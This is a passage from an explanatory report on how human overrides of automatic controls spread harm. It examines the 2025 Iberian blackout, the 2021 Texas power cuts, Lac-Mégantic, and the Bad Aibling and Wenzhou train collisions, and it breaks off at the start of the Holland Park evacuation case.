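Half an hour before the collapse, the operators were dealing with a different problem, swings in power between regions. Generators across continental Europe turn in step, but the lines between regions do not hold them rigidly together. A group of machines in Spain can run slightly ahead of machines farther east and then slightly behind, while power surges back and forth on the lines between them. Damping is the tendency of these swings to die away. If it is too weak, the swings can persist or grow until relays disconnect lines and power stations.

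The first large oscillation began at 12:03 and lasted almost five minutes, with a swing about every 1.6 seconds. In places it moved the voltage of the 400 kV network by as much as 30 kV, according to *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), a report by Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's transmission grid. Another oscillation lasted from 12:19 to 12:22, with a swing about every five seconds. It followed a known pattern in which large areas of the European grid move against one another.

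The Spanish and French operators responded under a common protocol, with three main measures:

1. Red Eléctrica put internal 400 kV lines back into service, which ties the grid together more tightly.
2. It reduced exports, since a heavily loaded border is more prone to swings. Scheduled exports to France fell by 1,300 MW in two steps, to 1,000 MW, and those to Portugal fell by 545 MW.
3. The operators changed the mode of the direct-current link between France and Spain.

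Only the change of mode was strictly an override, because the other measures were manual interventions that left the automated controllers alone. The link normally imitates an ordinary line, as the American Electric Power Research Institute notes (EPRI, 2025). A controller raises or lowers the power on the link as the two grids move relative to each other. The operators replaced this with a fixed 1,000 MW from Spain to France so that the power would stay constant through the swings.

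The protocol dated back to an incident in December 2016, when a line between Spain and France disconnected unexpectedly and set off oscillations. Operators suppressed them by reducing the power sent across the border. The two companies then used simulations to develop a fuller strategy, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). The operators in 2025 were therefore following a prepared plan, unlike the dispatchers at Landesbergen.

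### How calming the swings raised the voltage

Alternating current builds up and releases electric and magnetic fields in the equipment it passes through. Reactive power is the power that moves back and forth as this happens. A local surplus raises the voltage, and a shortage lowers it. The reactive power a line produces depends mainly on its voltage and hardly changes with load, but the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current.

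Cutting exports and reconnecting lines both steady the swings, but they also leave surplus reactive power, which raises the voltage. Suppose a line produces 60 units of reactive power and absorbs 60 at its usual load. If the operator halves the current by cutting exports, the line absorbs only 15 units, leaving a surplus of 45. If the operator instead keeps the exports and reconnects an identical line alongside, each line carries half the current. Together they produce 120 units and absorb 30, leaving a surplus of 90.

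Two features of the Spanish grid strengthened the effect. To reduce exports, Red Eléctrica accepted the cheapest offers from power producers to cut their output, and these came mostly from solar plants in the south. Their power had been crossing much of the country to reach France, so the cut reduced the load on many lines. Under Spanish rules, the solar plants also absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to the electricity they generated, so when they generated less, they absorbed less, regardless of the voltage.

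The oscillations had also led operators to disconnect equipment that could have held the voltage down. Voltages were often too low while the oscillations lasted, so Red Eléctrica disconnected a series of shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. After 12:22 the voltage rose, and staff began to reconnect the reactors by hand. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of the country's reactor capacity was in service, according to ENTSO-E's presentation *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). There was no time to connect the rest. Red Eléctrica had also asked a gas-fired power station in Andalusia to start up and help control the voltage, but the station needed an hour and a half to start.

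### Ninety seconds

Power Magazine reports that by 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and voltages had settled below 420 kV. Voltages then began to climb. Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, so they absorbed less reactive power. Smaller wind and solar plants lost another 208 MW, some for unknown reasons.

At 12:32:57, protection against high voltage disconnected a transformer near Granada that was delivering 355 MW. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), a presentation of the factual report, gives a reading of 417.9 kV on the transformer's 400 kV side, which was well inside Spain's permitted range. The transformer also had a 220 kV side, and a rapid change on one side can produce too high a voltage on the other.

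Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage at the remaining plants. Two substations near Badajoz lost 727 MW of generation at 12:33:16, and another 928 MW disconnected within the next two seconds. At 12:33:19, the grids of Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe. Automatic equipment disconnected customers, as it had in western Europe in 2006, but could not stop this collapse. It was designed to correct a shortage of power, and disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further by reducing the load on the lines.

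The alternating-current lines to France tripped at 12:33:21. The direct-current link kept exporting at its fixed setting until 12:33:24, although the peninsula was by then severely short of power. Red Eléctrica argues that overriding the link's usual mode changed nothing. In *Incidente 28 abril 2025 Informe del Operador del Sistema*, it simulated the same events with the link left in that mode. The cascade still occurred, with more than 12,000 MW of generation lost in the first five seconds, and the link would have switched to fixed power automatically after three seconds. However, the simulation comes from the company whose decisions are in dispute, and it tests only the link's mode, not what would have happened without the reconnected lines or the lower exports.

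### How much weight the panel gives the operators' measures

The panel found that the measures against the oscillations worked but also raised the voltage, which stayed within the operating range. It did not assign a percentage to any factor. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes the collapse to many interacting factors. It names oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, differing practices in regulating voltage, rapid cuts in output, generator disconnections, and uneven ability to stabilise the grid. It does not list the measures separately.

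They do appear in the panel's more detailed account, as part of one condition among seven in its simplified diagram of causes.

| Condition in the panel's diagram | How it arose |
|---|---|
| Lighter load on transmission lines | The measures against the oscillations, and later the growing flow from the transmission grid into local grids as small generators dropped out |
| Generators absorbed less reactive power | Rapid cuts in output and the first disconnections |
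| Little margin between permitted voltage and disconnection | Spain allowed up to 435 kV, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV |
| Weak voltage support from conventional power stations | Some diverged from the required level too often, with no economic penalty |
| No response to voltage from renewable plants | The rules fixed their reactive power in proportion to their output |
| Manual operation of shunt reactors | Staff needed time to decide and switch |
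| Further loss of absorption | More plants and customers disconnected as the voltage rose |

*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, an analysis by the UK Energy Research Centre, quotes the sentence in the final report that comes closest to ranking the causes: "the key phenomenon in the incident was the non-effectiveness of voltage control". The panel's simulations support this. According to Power Magazine, they showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, whereas more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating machines, would not have kept Spain's grid synchronized with Europe's. In the magazine's summary, the oscillations shaped the conditions in which the blackout happened but did not directly cause it.

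Although voltages were found to have stayed within the permitted range, a grid near the top of that range could be close to losing generators. Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, and some plants disconnected earlier than the rules allowed. The measures therefore reduced a safety margin that was already smaller than the official limits implied.

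WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) points out that the panel could not establish why certain units had disconnected before the blackout, because some power plant owners told it they had no fault records. Simulations cannot fill this gap in the evidence.

The Spanish case is less clear than the German one on the four-part test. The operators did replace automatic control on the direct-current link, but they were trying to steady the whole interconnected grid, which included most of what then failed. Portugal is the strongest candidate for harm elsewhere, since no generator there disconnected until the Spanish cascade was well under way. It is unknown whether the harm would have been smaller without the operators' measures. Leaving the oscillations alone was also risky, and one nuclear power station had warned that it might disconnect because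 of them.

### Who blames whom

Red Eléctrica maintains that all its measures were necessary and that damping the oscillations had to come first. It points out that the oscillations had lowered the voltage, so measures that raised it did not look dangerous. It blames the failure on conventional power stations that did not control voltage as the rules required. It traces the 12:03 oscillation to a fault in the controls of one solar plant in the province of Badajoz.

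That explanation somewhat weakens its praise for the protocol. Red Eléctrica itself writes that if one plant was driving the swings, they would have stopped when the plant settled down. In that case, the measures may have contributed little to ending that oscillation, though the operators could not have known this at the time.

The generating companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's review. EPRI says the review assigns no blame, but most of its criticism concerns how the system was run. The number of voltage-controlling power stations scheduled that day was the lowest recorded in 2025. That morning, operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage. Within ten minutes, they took 17 reactors out of service, put five lines back in and twice changed the voltage setting of the direct-current link. They switched one reactor in the south six times in three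 hours.

EPRI is concerned that staff could not have understood the consequences of switching at that pace. The programs that check a grid's security typically run every five to fifteen minutes, so their latest results are out of date after a burst of switching. EPRI could not tell from the public reports which tools the Spanish control room had, or whether any predicted the rise in voltage.

EPRI also disputes that the measures worked well. It estimates that damping was close to zero during the oscillations and infers from the oscillations' return that operators had treated only the symptoms. This argument is less persuasive than the rest of the review, because damping measured during an oscillation is bound to look poor and doesn't show what the measures achieved afterwards. EPRI's question about hydroelectric plants is harder to answer. Spain has about 20,000 MW of hydropower, much of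 it quick to start, and many of the large units can damp swings and control voltage at the same time. Using these plants might have avoided the side effect, and the public reports don't explain why operators didn't do so.

In June 2025, the Spanish government's committee divided responsibility for the blackout. It found that the grid lacked voltage control either because Red Eléctrica had not scheduled the right resources or because the scheduled resources did not respond as required, according to Energymagz's *Spain attributes April power outage to grid instability and control failures*. Balkan Green Energy News' *Spain voltage control insufficient April blackout* reported that the committee also found that the measures against the oscillations contributed to the rise in voltage.

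The scheduling dispute is partly about one unit in Andalusia, which became unavailable on the evening of 27 April. Another unit replaced it overnight. According to Gouverneur, Red Eléctrica assessed the grid's security on the morning of the blackout and decided that the grid didn't need a replacement unit for the rest of the day. The panel found shortcomings on both sides and left liability to the national authorities.

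### What the panel recommended

Most of the panel's proposals would reduce the need for people to intervene quickly:

- Renewable plants should respond to the voltage itself wherever possible.
- Shunt reactors should switch automatically.
- Spain should keep its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV, the range used elsewhere in Europe.
- Operators should be able to see in real time how much reactive power they have in reserve.
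- Grid companies should check that generators' protection settings match what the system needs.
- Emergency plans should cover fast changes in voltage as well as shortages of power.

The panel wants a common European framework for damping oscillations, with better monitoring that can locate their source as they happen. That could help operators choose between disconnecting a faulty plant and changing power flows across a whole country.

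The two inquiries agree most on the need for more information about small installations. After the 2006 disturbance, UCTE asked for frequent data from small plants on distribution grids. In 2025, Red Eléctrica estimated that almost 700 MW of the unexplained change in demand after the oscillations came from installations too small for it to observe, including rooftop solar panels. The panel asked for urgent study of such installations and for joint drills among transmission companies, distribution companies and power producers.

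UCTE's advice to simulate remedies in advance would have stopped the busbar coupling, because a calculation would have shown that the current would rise. The advice would have been a weaker safeguard in Spain, because the Spanish and French companies had already simulated their protocol, and it worked as designed. To catch the side effect, they would have had to simulate the voltage as well as the swings, using that day's power stations and the actual settings at which plants disconnect. Some of those settings did not match the rules, so even a careful simulation based on the rules could have shown no problem.

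## What happens when the thing switched off was keeping something else safe?

In February 2021, grid operators in Texas cut power to millions of people to stop the state's grid from collapsing. Some of the cuts hit gas wells and processing plants that supplied fuel to power stations. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec shut down a burning locomotive whose engine was keeping air in the brakes of a parked oil train. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, and 47 people died. In both cases, people had good reasons for switching something off, but the damage spread because another system depended on it, which is one of the five routes described earlier.

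In both cases, one part of a system depended on another, but nothing people consulted before switching off the second part recorded this dependency. People may still know about such a dependency. Federal investigators had described the one in Texas ten years earlier, and the railway controller who spoke to the firefighters in Quebec was a qualified locomotive engineer.

### Nine minutes in Texas

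The grid operator ERCOT manages about 90 per cent of the electricity demand in Texas. Gas-fired power stations make up about half of its generating capacity, and it can import only about 1,220 MW from neighbouring grids. When an Arctic front arrived in mid-February 2021, power stations froze or ran short of fuel while heating pushed demand to a winter record.

ERCOT's grid frequency began to fall soon after midnight on 15 February. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the official inquiry by the US federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that writes the country's grid reliability standards (NERC), reconstructed the next two hours.

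| Time | Frequency (Hz) | Total cuts ordered (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1:20 | 59.944 | 1,000 |
| 1:45 | 59.820 | 2,000 |
| 1:50 | 59.496 | 5,000 |
| 1:55 | 59.306 | 8,500 |
| 2:00 | Rising towards 60 | 10,500 |

If the frequency had stayed below 59.4 Hz for nine minutes, relays could have disconnected another 17,000 MW of generation and perhaps blacked out the whole grid. It stayed below that level for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. Other relays automatically disconnect customers to stop the frequency falling, but the first group was set to act at 59.3 Hz, and the frequency fell no lower than 59.304 Hz. Automatic relays disconnected only about 276 MW of customer demand. The frequency could therefore have stayed between the two settings until the generators disconnected, so the operators' manual cuts were filling a gap in the automatic protection.

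More power stations failed during the day, and the cuts reached 20,000 MW by seven in the evening and lasted nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power at some point, some for as long as four days, though ice damage to power lines caused some of these outages. At least 210 people died during the storm, mostly from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

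### How the cuts reached the gas supply

The damage came back to the grid in a loop:

1. ERCOT told local grid companies how many megawatts to disconnect.
2. Each company chose which circuits to switch off.
3. Some of these circuits supplied gas wells and processing plants that needed electricity to run.
4. Those sites stopped, and less gas entered the pipelines.
5. Gas-fired power stations that could not get enough fuel reduced their output or shut down.
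6. With less power available, ERCOT had to keep more customers disconnected.

The grid companies had lists of critical customers, such as hospitals, police stations and waterworks, whose circuits they tried to leave on. To get a site listed, a gas company had to tell its local grid company that the site was critical, and most of the gas producers and processors the inquiry surveyed lacked this protection. According to the state's oil and gas regulator, one reason may have been that the application form excluded "field services", which normally include gas producers. At least one producer had signed some of its sites up for a programme in which large customers agree to disconnect when power is short.

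The division of work also hid the problem. ERCOT ordered the cuts without anticipating that they would reduce the gas supply to power stations. The companies that chose which circuits to cut often didn't know which of their customers supplied that gas. Gas pipelines had fewer problems because their owners had put backup generators or batteries at all major sites.

This had happened before, during a freeze in 2011. Federal investigators named power cuts, frozen wells and icy roads as the three principal causes of lost gas production. They recommended that grid companies review which gas sites were critical.

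### How much of the lost gas was due to the cuts

FERC and NERC attribute 58 per cent of the lost gas production to freezing and other effects of the weather, and 23.5 per cent to loss of electricity. The second figure includes both sites that operators cut off and sites that lost power because of storm damage. The inquiry could not separate the two, so the share due to the cuts is unknown.

The timing gives some indication of how much the power cuts contributed. Loss of electricity accounted for 18.1 per cent of the lost gas production on 14 February and 21.6 per cent on 17 February, when production was lowest. That is a small rise, but the gas industry's day runs from nine in the morning to nine the next morning, so the 14 February figure already includes more than seven hours of cuts. At processing plants, the share rose from 15 to 21 per cent. However, 60 per cent of the gas-fired generating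 units that had fuel problems already had them before ERCOT disconnected any customers.

Gas supply problems caused 27.3 per cent of the generator failures across Texas and the neighbouring grids. If loss of electricity caused 23.5 per cent of those problems, it caused about 6 per cent of all the failures, and the operators' cuts caused only part of that. This estimate is rough and could be well off, because it mixes volumes of gas with counts of failures. But the cuts almost certainly worsened a shortage that freezing had started, and were not its main cause.

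The cuts also weakened the automatic protection. Grid companies in Texas must reserve at least a quarter of demand for automatic disconnection, but the cuts were so large that some companies had to use circuits from this reserve. A circuit that is already off can't help when the frequency falls again. Using the reserved circuits was, strictly speaking, an override. The inquiry accepted it as the lesser evil, but recommended that companies start with the circuits whose relays would act last.

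### What a collapse would have meant

After a total blackout, ERCOT would have had to restart the grid from black-start units, which are generators that can start without outside power. It had 28, all of which used gas as their main fuel. At 1:45, when the danger was greatest, six were unavailable or limited, and over the course of the storm 82 per cent failed in some way. The direct-current links to neighbouring grids were too small to make up for this.

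A blackout would also have cut power to every gas site that lacked its own generator. The grid would have needed gas to restart, but much of the gas industry could not have supplied it without grid power. FERC and NERC do not estimate how long recovery would have taken, but it would probably have been much slower than reconnecting customers to a grid that was still running.

The cuts were therefore probably right, and the four-part test excludes deliberate sacrifices of this kind. The choice of circuits is a separate question. If the companies had disconnected the same number of megawatts elsewhere and left the gas sites on, power stations would have had more fuel and the cuts might have been smaller.

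In June 2021, Texas passed Senate Bill 3, which set up a committee to map the state's electricity supply chain, including the gas sites that power stations rely on, and to update the map every year. It also required the state's electricity and gas regulators to write rules for designating gas sites as critical customers. Only sites that have prepared for severe weather can qualify, because keeping a well's power on does little good if the well freezes.

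Federal regulators approved a rule requiring generators to have cold-weather plans from April 2023. The inquiry recommended further changes to the national standards, including protecting critical gas sites from both manual and automatic cuts and banning reliance on those sites for voluntary disconnection. It set the winter of 2023–24 as the target for proposing these rules.

### The brakes at Lac-Mégantic

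Late on 5 July 2013, a locomotive engineer working alone parked a train on a slope at Nantes, about seven miles from Lac-Mégantic. The train had five locomotives and 72 tank cars carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil. The engineer shut down four of the locomotives and left the lead one running, although it was smoking heavily.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* describes three kinds of brake on the train:

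- **Automatic brakes** work on every vehicle. A pipe along the train holds air at about 90 pounds per square inch (psi). When the pressure drops quickly, a valve on each car applies the brakes, using air stored on that car.
- **Independent brakes** work only on the locomotives. Air pressure pushes the brake shoes against the wheels, so the brakes weaken when air leaks out.
- **Hand brakes** are mechanical and need no air. Someone has to tighten each one by turning a wheel.

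The engineer applied the independent air brakes and seven hand brakes, then released the automatic air brakes. Canadian rules required enough hand brakes to hold the train without the air brakes, and the engineer should have tested this by releasing all the air brakes. The engineer left the independent brakes on during the test, so the train did not move and the test did not reveal that the hand brakes were too weak.

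| | Braking force (pounds) |
|---|---|
| Needed to hold the train | 146,700 |
| Seven hand brakes | 48,600 |
| Independent brakes at full pressure | 215,500 |
| Independent brakes at 27 psi | 97,400 |

While the lead engine ran, its compressor replaced the air that leaked from the brake system, and the train had far more braking force than it needed. But the hand brakes supplied only a third of the necessary force, so the train depended on the engine for the rest.

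### An hour after the fire

At 23:40, someone reported a fire on the train. Oil had built up in the lead locomotive after a makeshift engine repair failed, then ignited in the exhaust stack. Firefighters shut the engine down with the emergency fuel cut-off, which put out the fire, and then switched off the electrical breakers. Both actions followed the railway's instructions. The railway could not reach anyone with experience of driving and repairing locomotives, so it sent a track foreman. The foreman and the firefighters discussed the train's condition with the railway's traffic controller and then left.

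The engine had stopped at 23:58. Air pressure in the pipe soon began to fall by about 1 psi a minute, too slowly for the valves on the cars to respond, so the automatic brakes never came on. Meanwhile, the independent brakes gradually weakened. At 00:58, their pressure was down to 27 psi. The two working sets of brakes now provided about 146,000 pounds of force, just under what was needed to hold the train, and it began to roll.

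The train reached 65 miles an hour before it derailed near the centre of town. About 6 million litres of oil spilled, and the fires and explosions destroyed 40 buildings.

At least three other safeguards could have prevented this. One was a safety device that brakes the train if the engineer stops responding to alarms. On most locomotives, this device also applies the brakes when the electricity is switched off, so the firefighters' last step, opening the breakers, would have secured the train. But a previous owner had connected this locomotive's device directly to the battery, so it stayed on and didn't apply the brakes. Investigators tested eight locomotives from the same railway, and five also failed to brake when the breakers were opened. No rule required locomotives to brake when their power was cut.

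Two of the locomotives that the engineer had shut down had another safeguard, a system that automatically restarts the engine when brake pressure falls. Shutting a locomotive down by hand disables this system. Most of the railway's crews also shut locomotives down by hand when they left trains at Nantes.

More hand brakes would also have held the train. The engineer had applied seven, and the railway's minimum for a train of this length was nine. Two more on the tank cars would have brought the force to only about 66,000 pounds, which was not enough. Based on the force that investigators measured on surviving tank cars, the engineer would have needed about twelve more. In a trial on a similar train, shutting down four locomotives and applying 18 hand brakes took eight minutes longer than shutting them down and applying seven.

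Lac-Mégantic meets the four-part test more fully than Texas does, although it took two interventions. The engineer disabled the automatic restart, and the firefighters stopped the only engine still running. The harm occurred in a town miles away, and the brakes would probably have held if either safeguard had remained in place and worked. The firefighters could have safely shut down the burning locomotive if someone had first tightened enough hand brakes or started another locomotive to keep the air brakes charged.

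### What does this part do for others while it runs?

The parked train depended on the engine to keep its air brakes working, because the engineer had not applied enough hand brakes. Someone reading the railway's rules would not have learned this. The rules barred staff from ever relying on air brakes to hold a parked train, so if staff followed them, the engine could stop at any time without affecting safety. The rule for a smoking engine required staff to shut it down and did not mention brakes.

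The hand-brake test was designed to catch this by removing a support while someone is still there to restore it. If the engineer had released all the air brakes, the train would have started to move, and the engineer could have stopped it and tightened more hand brakes. Grid operators can't safely run an equivalent test by cutting power to a state's gas fields during a freeze. They need to know about the dependency beforehand, for example from a register, and registers go out of date. The 2011 investigators noted that gas companies were increasingly using electric compressors instead of gas-powered ones, which made wells and pipelines more dependent on the grid.

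More time does not help if nobody knows what to look for. ERCOT's operators had minutes to act, while at Lac-Mégantic almost an hour passed between the shutdown and when the train began to move, which was plenty of time to tighten more hand brakes. But the fire was out, so the people at the scene had no obvious reason to stay.

Protecting every part that might support something else also causes problems. In Texas, so many circuits were off limits, because they served critical customers or belonged to the automatic reserve, that some grid companies could not rotate the outages. The same customers went without power for many hours or even days. Adding every gas site to the protected lists would have left even fewer circuits available for rotation, so grid companies also need to know which sites power stations depend on.

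## What happens when railway staff bypass the signalling?

A train can't steer around an obstacle, and its driver often can't see far enough ahead to stop in time. The trains that collided near Bad Aibling, Germany, in 2016 had strong brakes but still needed about 300 metres to stop from 100 km/h. Railways therefore rely on signals to keep trains apart, and automatic equipment determines when a signal can let a train proceed. Staff need a way to move trains when that equipment fails, but bypassing it can endanger other trains on the same track.

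### How signalling keeps trains apart

Railways divide their lines into block sections, lengths of track that normally hold one train at a time. Devices beside the rails detect whether a section is empty, for example by counting the axles that enter and leave. On a single-track line, another train may be about to enter an empty section from the far end, so German regulations require both that the section is empty and that no opposing train has a claim on the track as far as the next passing place.

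The interlocking enforces these conditions. To send a train out of a station like Bad Aibling, the signaller presses one button for the start of the route and another for its end. The interlocking compares the route with all the others in force. If there is no conflict, it sets and locks the points and clears the signal; otherwise the signal stays red.

Automatic train protection brakes a train if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. On London's Central line, the track transmits a coded speed limit to each train. The emergency brakes come on if the train exceeds the limit or stops detecting the code, according to *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch.

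Engineers design this equipment so that most faults hold trains back. A broken axle counter, for instance, may show an empty section as occupied, which keeps the signal red until someone repairs the counter. Without a bypass, one small fault could strand every train on the line. German regulations allow exceptions to the spacing rules during faults, and many German signals have a set of white lights, called a substitute signal, that authorises the driver to pass a red signal. The signaller then has to make the checks that the interlocking would have made.

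### The signaller's steps at Bad Aibling

Early on 9 February 2016, one signaller at Bad Aibling, in Bavaria, was controlling three stations on a single-track line. An eastbound and a westbound train were due to pass each other at Kolbermoor, the next station to the east, but the eastbound train was about four minutes late. The official investigation, the Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung's *Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (2018), reconstructed what happened next.

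| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| By 06:38 | The signaller sets a route for the westbound train to leave Kolbermoor |
| 06:40:47 | The westbound train stops at Kolbermoor, with a clear signal ahead |
| 06:42:41 | The eastbound train arrives at Bad Aibling |
| 06:43 | The signaller gives it a substitute signal, and it leaves at 06:43:38 |
| 06:45:02 | The westbound train leaves Kolbermoor on time |
| 06:45 | The signaller gives the eastbound train a second substitute signal, at a block signal just beyond its next stop, Bad Aibling Kurpark |
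| 06:46:20 | The signaller starts an emergency call, which does not reach either driver |
| 06:46:56 | The trains collide head-on |

Eleven people died that day, and a twelfth died two months later.

The signaller had cleared the westbound train too early, mistakenly believing that the trains were due to pass at Bad Aibling. Playing an online game on a mobile phone probably contributed to this mistake. The signaller had actively played it for about 22 of the 31 minutes before 06:41, but not during the steps that followed. On realising that the trains should pass at Kolbermoor, the signaller changed the eastbound train's platform track but left the westbound train's route in place.

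The interlocking then kept the eastbound train's signal at red because the line was already reserved for the westbound train. This was correct, but the signaller thought it was a fault. The safe solution was for the signaller to have the westbound driver confirm that the train would stay at Kolbermoor, then return its signal to red and cancel its route. The eastbound train could then have left on an ordinary clear signal.

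The signaller tried to reset the supposed fault by pressing an auxiliary button together with the button for the eastbound block signal, but this had no effect. Pressing the auxiliary button with the westbound signal's button would have released the lock and turned the signal at Kolbermoor red. That would also have broken the rules, since nobody had made the required checks, but it would probably have prevented the crash.

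The signaller then used the panel to check for trains on the line. The line was empty because the westbound train was still standing at Kolbermoor, but the check could not detect a train that had permission to enter and had not yet set off. The rules required the signaller to make sure that the last train cleared in the opposite direction had arrived. They also required the signaller to order the eastbound driver to run on sight, slowly enough to stop short of an obstruction, but the driver received no such order.

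The substitute signals had few safeguards. The first worked only when the points were locked, and the second only when a train was in the section before it. Neither required the interlocking to confirm that no opposing train had a clear signal. Both trains' protection equipment was working but did not stop them, because one train had a clear signal and the other had permission to pass red signals.

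The signaller recognised the danger 36 seconds before the collision. The radio had one emergency call for train drivers and another for maintenance workers and neighbouring signallers. The signaller mistakenly used the second, and did so again after the crash. The annual training had included practice in calling drivers, but in calm conditions, and the signaller had never had to make a real emergency call. Investigators concluded that the call made before the crash would have prevented it if the drivers had received the call and reacted normally.

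### What else contributed at Bad Aibling

The investigators attributed the collision to several errors by the signaller. They also found that incomplete information on the panel, rules that were hard to apply and poor local instructions had made the collision more likely.

On many similar lines, the panel shows which direction trains may travel, and the signaller has to press buttons to change it. The equipment between Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor set the direction automatically with the first route, so the panel had no direction display. A 1984 instruction called for manual direction changes on lines like this one, but required upgrades to existing equipment only as funds allowed. The panel also lit up only part of an occupied block section. It did show that the westbound train had a clear signal, but the signaller overlooked this.

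The rules were written for stations that each had their own signaller. Before sending a train without a normal signal, a signaller was supposed to notify the colleague at the next station, who would block the opposite direction and confirm this. At Bad Aibling, one person had both jobs, so there was no colleague who might have noticed the westbound train's route. The rules were also spread over several documents, none of which included an instruction to first find out why a signal would not clear.

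Staff at this signal box had used the substitute signal twelve times since 12 November 2015, including twice that morning. Investigators found plausible reasons for the other ten uses, so staff were not habitually careless with it. Twelve uses are too few to estimate the risk of a substitute signal, but they suggest that staff usually had a good reason for giving one. That may have made it easier to believe in a fault that did not exist.

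### Faulty equipment at Wenzhou

On 23 July 2011, a high-speed train hit another from behind near Wenzhou, in eastern China. The crash killed 40 people and injured 172, according to Yang and Cao's (2012) briefing for the National University of Singapore. Unlike at Bad Aibling, the signalling equipment was faulty.

The official inquiry reported to China's State Council that lightning had blown a fuse in the equipment that collected information about the track, according to the trade publication Railway Gazette. The equipment kept reporting a section as empty because it had been empty before the fuse blew, so signals could show clear even when a train was in the section.

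A dispatcher told the driver of the first train, D3115, to continue on sight at less than 20 km/h if the signalling stopped the train. The automatic protection stopped it, and the driver spent about seven minutes trying to override the protection. Meanwhile, the second train, D301, received permission to proceed along the same line. D3115 had only just started moving again when D301 hit it.

The blown fuse and the design that turned it into a false clear signal contributed most to the collision. If the equipment had shown the section as occupied when it lost its information, the signals and automatic protection should have stopped D301, whatever the driver of D3115 was doing.

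Staff then let D301 proceed, although they knew that the signalling was faulty and that D3115 might have to stop. They had reason to confirm that D3115 had reached the next station before sending another train. The dispatchers failed to intervene, relying on signals they should have overruled.

The driver's switch to on-sight running probably added almost nothing to the danger, which came from D3115 standing on a line that the signals showed as empty. If the override had worked at once, D3115 might have been out of the way before D301 arrived. The protection equipment lengthened the stop, though it was responding as designed to the information it received.

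The inquiry held 54 people responsible, including a former railway minister, but neither driver. It criticised the design of the control equipment, the railway's management and its response to the failure. These findings support the ranking above, although the inquiry's division of blame does not measure how much each factor contributed.

### The four-part test

| Question | Bad Aibling | Wenzhou |
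|---|---|---|
| Was automatic control in place? | Yes, and working | Yes, but faulty |
| Did a person change its course? | Yes, with substitute signals | Yes, by overriding the first train's protection |
| Did harm fall outside the part the person was protecting? | Yes, on the westbound train as well as the eastbound one | Yes, on the second train as well as the first |
| Would the harm have been smaller without the intervention? | Almost certainly | Probably not |

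Bad Aibling is a full example of an operator override causing harm elsewhere. Without the substitute signals, the eastbound train would have stayed at the station until the signaller resolved the conflict or the westbound train arrived. A better panel might have prevented the mistake, but the collision would not have happened without the override.

Wenzhou fails the fourth question because a ban on overriding train protection would not have prevented the collision and might have left D3115 standing on the line for longer. Staff there needed to distrust the signals for the second train, while the signaller at Bad Aibling needed to trust a red signal, so no general instruction to trust or distrust the equipment can cover both accidents. Staff need an independent way to find out where the trains are and which have permission to move.

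### How holding one train delays others

Most interventions on a railway carry the much milder risk of delay. In the Bad Aibling timetable, for example, the eastbound train was due at Kolbermoor at 06:44, and the westbound train was due to leave a minute later. Because the eastbound train was four minutes late, the westbound train would also have had to leave about four minutes late.

If the signaller had moved the meeting to Bad Aibling instead, the westbound train could have left Kolbermoor on time at 06:45. It would have reached Bad Aibling at 06:51 if it took the same six minutes as the eastbound train. The eastbound train, due to leave Bad Aibling at 06:38, would then have been 13 minutes late, raising the two trains' combined delay from about 8 minutes to 13. The investigators agreed that such a small delay did not justify moving the meeting.

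On a busy line, one delay can affect many trains. Suppose trains run every three minutes and need to be at least two minutes apart. If a signaller holds one train for five minutes, the next is four minutes late, and those behind it are three, two and one minutes late. The five-minute hold has caused ten more minutes of delay to other trains. If trains ran every two minutes, there would be no slack, and every following train would be five minutes late until a gap in the timetable.

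Britain's railway industry calls this reactionary delay and records it separately from the delay that caused it. Reactionary delay usually makes up more than half of all delay. This share gives an idea of how much depends on which trains signallers hold and which they let through. It does not mean that signallers' decisions cause most delays, since the first delay may come from a broken train or a track fault.

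### When signallers override automatic route setting

Many British signalling centres use automatic route setting, a program that requests routes for trains according to the timetable. When trains are late, it also chooses which should go first. The interlocking still checks every request, so a signaller who overrides the program can choose a poor order of trains but cannot set conflicting routes. Overriding it is therefore much safer than overriding the system at Bad Aibling.

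Nora Balfe, Sarah Sharples and John Wilson compared three levels of automation in an experiment with signallers, under both normal and disrupted conditions. At the lowest level, the signallers set every route themselves. At the middle level, trains followed paths defined in advance, and at the highest, a program set routes from timetable information. The signallers reported less workload as automation increased, even during disruption, and performance varied least between signallers at the highest level.

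Balfe and colleagues also observed experienced signallers at four signalling centres for 90 minutes each and asked them about their trust in the automation. Some intervened much more than others, even at workstations with very similar conditions. Trust was related to how much they intervened, and understanding what the program was doing mattered more than its reliability or competence.

The experiment gives good reason to leave the program on most of the time, but it compared levels of automation rather than individual overrides, so it doesn't show how often a signaller's decision to hold one train saves more time than the other trains lose. The observations suggest that habit and understanding partly determine who intervenes, so a high rate of overrides would not by itself show that the program was performing badly.

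### Why stopping a train can be dangerous

Stopping a train is often the safest response to a problem, but that depends on where it stops. On 25 August 2013, passengers on a busy Central line train in London noticed smoke and a burning smell as it left Holland Park station. A faulty motor was almost certainly the main cause. There was virtually no danger of fire, but the passengers didn't know this, and one of them pulled the emergency alarm.

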